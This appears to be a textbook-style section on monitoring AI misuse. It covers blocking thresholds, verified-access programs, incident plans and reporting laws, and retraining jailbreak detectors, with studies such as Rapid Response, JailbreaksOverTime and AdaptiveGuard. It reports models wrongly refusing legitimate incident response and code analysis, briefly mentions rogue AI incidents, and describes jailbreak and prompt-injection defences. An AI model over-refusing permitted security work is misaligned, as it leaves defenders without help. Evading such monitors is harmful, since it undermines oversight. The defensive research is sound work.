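Whether a block is worthwhile depends on the detector's precision, *p*, and on the chance *s* that blocking a harmful request stops the harm. If H is the harm such a request would cause and C is the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking does more good than harm when:

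p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

If every correct block prevents the harm, blocking at a precision of 1% is worthwhile only when the harm is more than 99 times as bad as a wrong block. At 50%, the harm only has to be worse than a wrong block. A company can rarely measure H or C precisely, but the formula explains why it might block inputs with weak signs of biological weapons work and only log those with weak signs of spam.

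C is unusually high in security work. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that defenders lose time they cannot recover when a model refuses to analyse malicious software during an attack. The main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. When the company's staff tried to investigate it with commercial models, the safeguards blocked them.

The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, which the safeguards could not distinguish from an attacker's own requests. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. This also kept the attacker's data and any stolen passwords on those machines. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) puts more emphasis on the time saved, since the AI-assisted analysis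 took hours instead of the usual days. Both may be right, because an AI-assisted analysis can start late and still finish sooner than a manual one.

Hugging Face's business includes hosting such models, so it could switch more easily than most victims could. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and prepare a fallback. One incident can't show how common the problem is, but smaller cases support the concern. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Claude Code blocked the request as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. Vaughan found dozens of reports from Codex users of false alarms. People rarely file a report when a detector works, so the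 false-positive rate can't be estimated from these cases.

Bianco also argues that attackers avoid this by using open models, and that state-sponsored groups did so after AI companies banned them. If half of the blocked attackers do the same harm with another model, *s* is 50%. At a precision of 1%, the harm then has to be 198 times as bad as a wrong block. The argument is weaker when the hosted model is much more capable than the open ones, but Bianco believes that most of that gap has closed, at least in reasoning.

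### Verified access

AI companies have responded to these complaints by relaxing some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. These checks give the monitor evidence that is not in the text.

In the earlier example of 100 misusers and 1,000 security professionals with similar requests, only 9% of the suspicious accounts belonged to misusers. If 900 of the professionals obtained verified access, and no misusers did, the remaining suspicious accounts would be 100 misusers and 100 professionals, so precision would rise to 50% with no change to the detector.

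Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers as of October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming security flaws | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
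| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Penetration-testing firms, which break into systems with the owner's permission, need proof such as an industry accreditation. Smaller firms without that proof can submit several other documents, including evidence that at least two of their testers hold relevant certificates. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest tier.

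Approval for even the lowest tier may take two days, so a team has to apply before an attack begins. A company approved for internal work needs separate permission for client work. A small firm that helps hospitals after break-ins could therefore have access for its own network but not for the hospitals' networks.

Anthropic also warns that it may still wrongly block approved users. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, although organisations with an existing exemption can keep that exemption for internal use.

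OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Approval for its Blue tier covers only a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product. The Red tier requires separate approval. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. For individuals, OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists hardware security keys among the items to check.

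These accounts attract thieves because they have weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. Verification reduces wrong blocks for those who can pass it, but makes it more important to notice when somebody else takes over an approved account.

### Incident plans

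A company can lose much of the available time deciding who is allowed to act. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that AI companies adopt the kind of incident plan that is common in cybersecurity. Their plan has four stages:

1. Preparation: identify threats, set the conditions that trigger a response, and name the people who can order it.
2. Monitoring and analysis: collect evidence about the model's use and pass serious cases to those people.
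3. Execution: restrict the model, tell customers and authorities, and switch essential services to a fallback.
4. Recovery and follow-up: repair the problem, restore service, and find out why it happened.

Restrictions after an alarm range from blocking one user to removing a model from the market. O'Brien and colleagues suggested automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly and human decisions for cases that need careful thought. They also wanted contracts to allow sudden restrictions, so a company would not have to negotiate with customers during an emergency.

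Shutting a model down becomes harder as more customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. A company whose model handles hospital calls would need a replacement ready before shutting it down. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, because they don't control the copies people have downloaded.

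Much of this proposal has since become ordinary practice, and Fable 5's automatic handover is a small restriction that the company prepared in advance. Newer guidance from OWASP also covers agents. It recommends containing critical incidents automatically, sending serious ones to immediate human review and putting the rest in a queue. It also advises companies to suspend routine log deletion during an investigation to preserve evidence.

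### Duties to report

The law also requires companies to report some incidents. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

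California's deadline starts at discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident months after it happened and still be on time. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering mostly death, injury and catastrophic risks. The Medicare breach probably falls outside it, as do ordinary jailbreaks and wrongly suspended accounts, so the public learns little from these laws about how well routine detection works.

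### The value of detection without a response

An alarm that nobody acts on in time can still be useful later. If a company only logs a new detector's alarms at first, it can estimate how many the detector would raise before deciding whether to let it block anything. Logs can also show which attacks are becoming more common, and they give investigators a record of what happened.

The August review could not stop the Medicare breach, but it led to the warning that let Services Australia confirm the flaw and work on fixing it. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI used the failures to build new tests. A company can similarly retrain a detector on attacks it recorded too late to stop.

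The formula at the start of this section therefore understates the value of detection, because it includes only harm from the incident that raised the alarm. But the later benefits depend on somebody reading the records and making a change. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI rated as critical but did not discover or disclose for months. During such a delay, the same weakness can cause further harm, even if the evidence is already in the logs.

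## Updating the detector with what it caught

A company can use past alarms to improve its detector in a loop of five steps:

1. A reviewer reads the flagged exchange and labels it an attack or a harmless novelty.
2. The company adds attacks to the guard model's training data. Harmless novelties can join that data as safe examples, or go into an anomaly detector's reference set, as the 20 Swahili conversations did.
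3. Developers retrain the detector.
4. They set the threshold again, because the new detector gives different scores.
5. They test it on old attacks and fresh harmless traffic, then release it.

Adding false alarms to the calibration set pushes the threshold too high. Suppose the set has 200,000 harmless exchanges and the threshold is the hundredth-highest score, for a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the company adds 100 harmless exchanges that raised false alarms, about 200 scores lie above the old threshold. The new hundredth-highest score is well above it, so the false-positive rate on live traffic falls to about 0.025% and the detector misses more attacks. The company can avoid this by calibrating on a fresh random sample of harmless traffic.

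### Turning one example into a thousand

A reviewer may have only one example of a new attack, which is very little to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few, instead of trying to build a defence that resists every jailbreak. In their method, a language model summarises the strategy of an observed jailbreak and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 of these prompts per strategy.

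Their benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a guard model that screens prompts. The defender sees a few successful attacks, then faces new ones that use either the same strategies or unseen variants of them. Each test uses 100 harmful requests that appear in no other set.

Of the five defences compared, fine-tuning the guard model worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on those strategies and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Much of this reduction came from the generated prompts. When the researchers instead trained the guard on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with 1.3% with the full set of generated prompts.

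The refusal rate on harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but the guard had also trained on harmless prompts from WildChat, so other users might see more refusals. The researchers also fixed the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the updated guard. The benchmark provides the defender's first examples, so it measures how well the loop learns from an attack but not how often the company notices one. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than misuse where a single answer does serious damage.

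Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the method on about 16,000 prompts from the company's red-teaming. Anthropic trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. False positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days. Even with such updates, Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak might be available on up to one day in five.

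### Letting the detector label its own data

Human labels for a whole week of traffic would cost too much, so Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested in *JailbreaksOverTime* whether a detector could label it instead. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

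A second version was retrained every week, using its own classifications of that week's prompts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, which was partly due to how the researchers built the data set. They drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 templates, choosing popular ones more often, so most of each week's attacks probably resembled earlier ones. When they tried two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones.

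Another monitor caught 51% and 79% of them. It looks for prompts that produced a harmful response, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and attaches ten other harmful requests to the jailbreak. If a small language model then gives at least five different kinds of harmful answer, the monitor reports a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks, which analysts can add to the training data.

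### How AdaptiveGuard learns from unfamiliar prompts

*AdaptiveGuard*, the filter designed around Transurban's customer queries, uses an anomaly score to choose what to learn from. The filter is a version of GPT-2 that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also averages its activations over the prompt and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one:

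d(x) = min(d_safe(x), d_unsafe(x))

The filter flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance d exceeds the 99th percentile for the training prompts. A plainly worded harmful request should lie near the unsafe average, so the ordinary classifier can handle it. A jailbreak written as program code should lie far from both the safe and unsafe averages. To encourage this, the developers used 17,176 existing jailbreaks in training alongside ordinary prompts.

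They tested it on 1,050 harmful requests disguised with ten kinds of jailbreak, including role-plays, ciphers and translation into Zulu. The detector flagged 95.5% of these with a precision of 96.8%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If only one live prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the detector would raise about 36 false flags for every correct one at the same error rates. A company would therefore have to review the flagged prompts before training on them as attacks.

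The filter updates itself with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. For each kind of jailbreak, the developers updated the filter on about 50 flagged prompts, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. The filter reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates and a maximum of 38. Llama Guard needed a median of 4 under the same procedure.

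The developers measured forgetting by retesting the filter on the 954 ordinary prompts. Its median F1 after the updates was 85%, and it varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points during them. The larger Llama Guard model scored 80%, as did a version of the filter in which the updates changed all the parameters instead of using LoRA.

That 80% may be no better than the score of a filter that called every prompt unsafe. Of the 954 prompts, 640 were unsafe, so if the developers counted unsafe prompts as the positives, such a filter would have an F1 of 2 × 640/(2 × 640 + 314), or 80.3%. The updates contained only harmful prompts, so they did nothing to keep the filter from drifting toward calling everything unsafe.

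The update test also used only jailbreaks that the detector had already flagged. The developers count 992 of these, slightly fewer than the reported recall implies. They left missed jailbreaks out of both the updates and the held-out prompts, so the test doesn't show that the filter can recover from attacks it missed.

In a further test, a single filter learned all ten kinds of jailbreak in turn and caught every held-out example. The developers conclude that it can still detect earlier attacks, but they describe testing each kind only after the filter was updated on that kind, not again after it had learned all ten.

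### An update loop in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, updates the safety filter it sells. When the filter lets a new threat through, staff spend about two hours confirming it and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new subject, all the harmless examples concern that subject too, so the filter cannot simply learn to block the subject. For gambling, for instance, the training examples include both advice on how to bet and advice against gambling.

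The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. It trains each new version from the original base model on everything kept so far, so developers can discard a bad update completely. It releases a version only if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

From April to June 2026, the loop handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. For the six that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, it took 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. It failed twice on an attack in a language with few speakers online, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. Sangfor's staff supplied the labels, and the main test sets came from the company's own traffic, so the scores measure agreement with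 Sangfor's rules. One of the six threats, false claims about which country a territory belongs to, is a category that depends heavily on local law.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the six threats. Its anomaly detector never fired on two of them, both kinds of misinformation in ordinary wording, so the filter never learned them. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on these two were 18.8% and 70.1%, while Sangfor's updated filter scored about 99% on both.

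### What goes wrong

As the misinformation cases show, updating a detector with what it caught leaves out the attacks that raised no alarm. A company can keep improving on the attacks it catches while missing another kind completely, so it also needs examples from elsewhere. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and runs stronger classifiers on stored exchanges, where a slow check doesn't delay users. OpenAI updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas in December 2025 after its automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injections. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

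Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when most alarms are false. In the earlier example of 50 correct and 5,000 false alarms a day, reviewers who mislabel 2% of alarms would add 49 real attacks and 100 harmless exchanges to the attack data, so two-thirds of the new examples labeled as attacks would be harmless. A detector that labels its own data can also reinforce its errors. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly self-training lowered recall from 98.0% to 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate.

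Normal use changes too. A new spreadsheet feature or a change in tax law can bring thousands of harmless questions that the detector has never seen. The company's own rules may also change, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that a classifier's policy is fixed at training. Probes also depend on the model they monitor. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that classifiers that use a model's embeddings are typically built on the assumption that an update leaves those embeddings unchanged. A company that replaces its model therefore has to retest its probes, even if users' behaviour stays the same.

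Updating a detector to catch one attack can make it worse at catching others, as happened with the changes to MTK's reference set. Sangfor's losses were small. After the gambling update, its detector's F1 on a general moderation benchmark fell from 77.8% to 73.8%, then recovered to 76.8% two versions later. The company's release rule covers earlier threats but not general benchmarks, so it would not have stopped an update that lowered the benchmark score further.

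A baseline that follows live traffic can start to treat misuse as normal. Suppose a company resets its threshold every week so that the top 0.1% of all exchanges raise an alarm, and a new jailbreak spreads until it makes up 0.4% of traffic. Even if every copy scores higher than every harmless exchange, the detector flags only a quarter of the copies. The flag rate stays at 0.1%, so it doesn't reveal the increase in misuse. But the threshold rises, so comparing it with one set on an older, checked sample can reveal the change.

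### A schedule for checking drift

Without new labels, a fall in accuracy produces no error message. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an automatic warning that compares a classifier's latest scores with an earlier sample. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |share of recent scores ≤ s − share of earlier scores ≤ s|

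If 5% of earlier scores were above 50 and 20% of recent ones are, D is at least 15 percentage points. With windows of 100 scores, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes Leong introduced while raising no alarms on matching streams without a change. But most of the changed streams switched from harmless prompts to mainly harmful ones, a far more abrupt change than would be normal in a live service. On mixed traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor. A large D shows only that the scores have changed, which may be because of a new product rather than a failing detector.

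People therefore still need to check samples, and a basic schedule has three parts.

| Check | When | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on a fresh harmless sample | Every week | More alarms than chance would explain |
| Replay of old attacks | After every update | Lower recall on any attack family |
| Random audit of traffic that raised no alarm | Every month | Any misuse |

For the weekly check, a company with a false-alarm target of 0.05% could draw 20,000 random exchanges. Staff need to read only the ones that raise an alarm, since nearly all the others are harmless. At the target rate, they should find about 10 false alarms, and they would find 16 or more in fewer than one week in twenty. If the true rate doubled, they would find 16 or more in about 84% of weeks.

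Like any other test, the replay should use attacks that developers have kept out of the training data and report recall for each family.

The audit is the only one of the three checks that can reveal attacks nobody has noticed, but it is weak against rare harms. If a share p of unflagged exchanges is misuse, the chance of finding none in n random exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is approximately:

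p ≈ 3/n

Finding no misuse in 3,000 exchanges shows only that its rate is probably below 0.1%. A service with 10 million exchanges a day could have almost 10,000 harmful ones and still be within that limit. In the earlier example, the detector misses 50 harmful exchanges a day, or one in 200,000, and an audit of 3,000 would have about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. To show that the rate is below one in 200,000, reviewers would have to read 600,000 exchanges and find no misuse, which would take 10,000 hours at a minute each.

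The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they read it. If they miss half of it, the limit from 3,000 exchanges doubles to 0.2%. A language model can check far more exchanges than people can, but one trained on the same examples as the detector may miss the same attacks.
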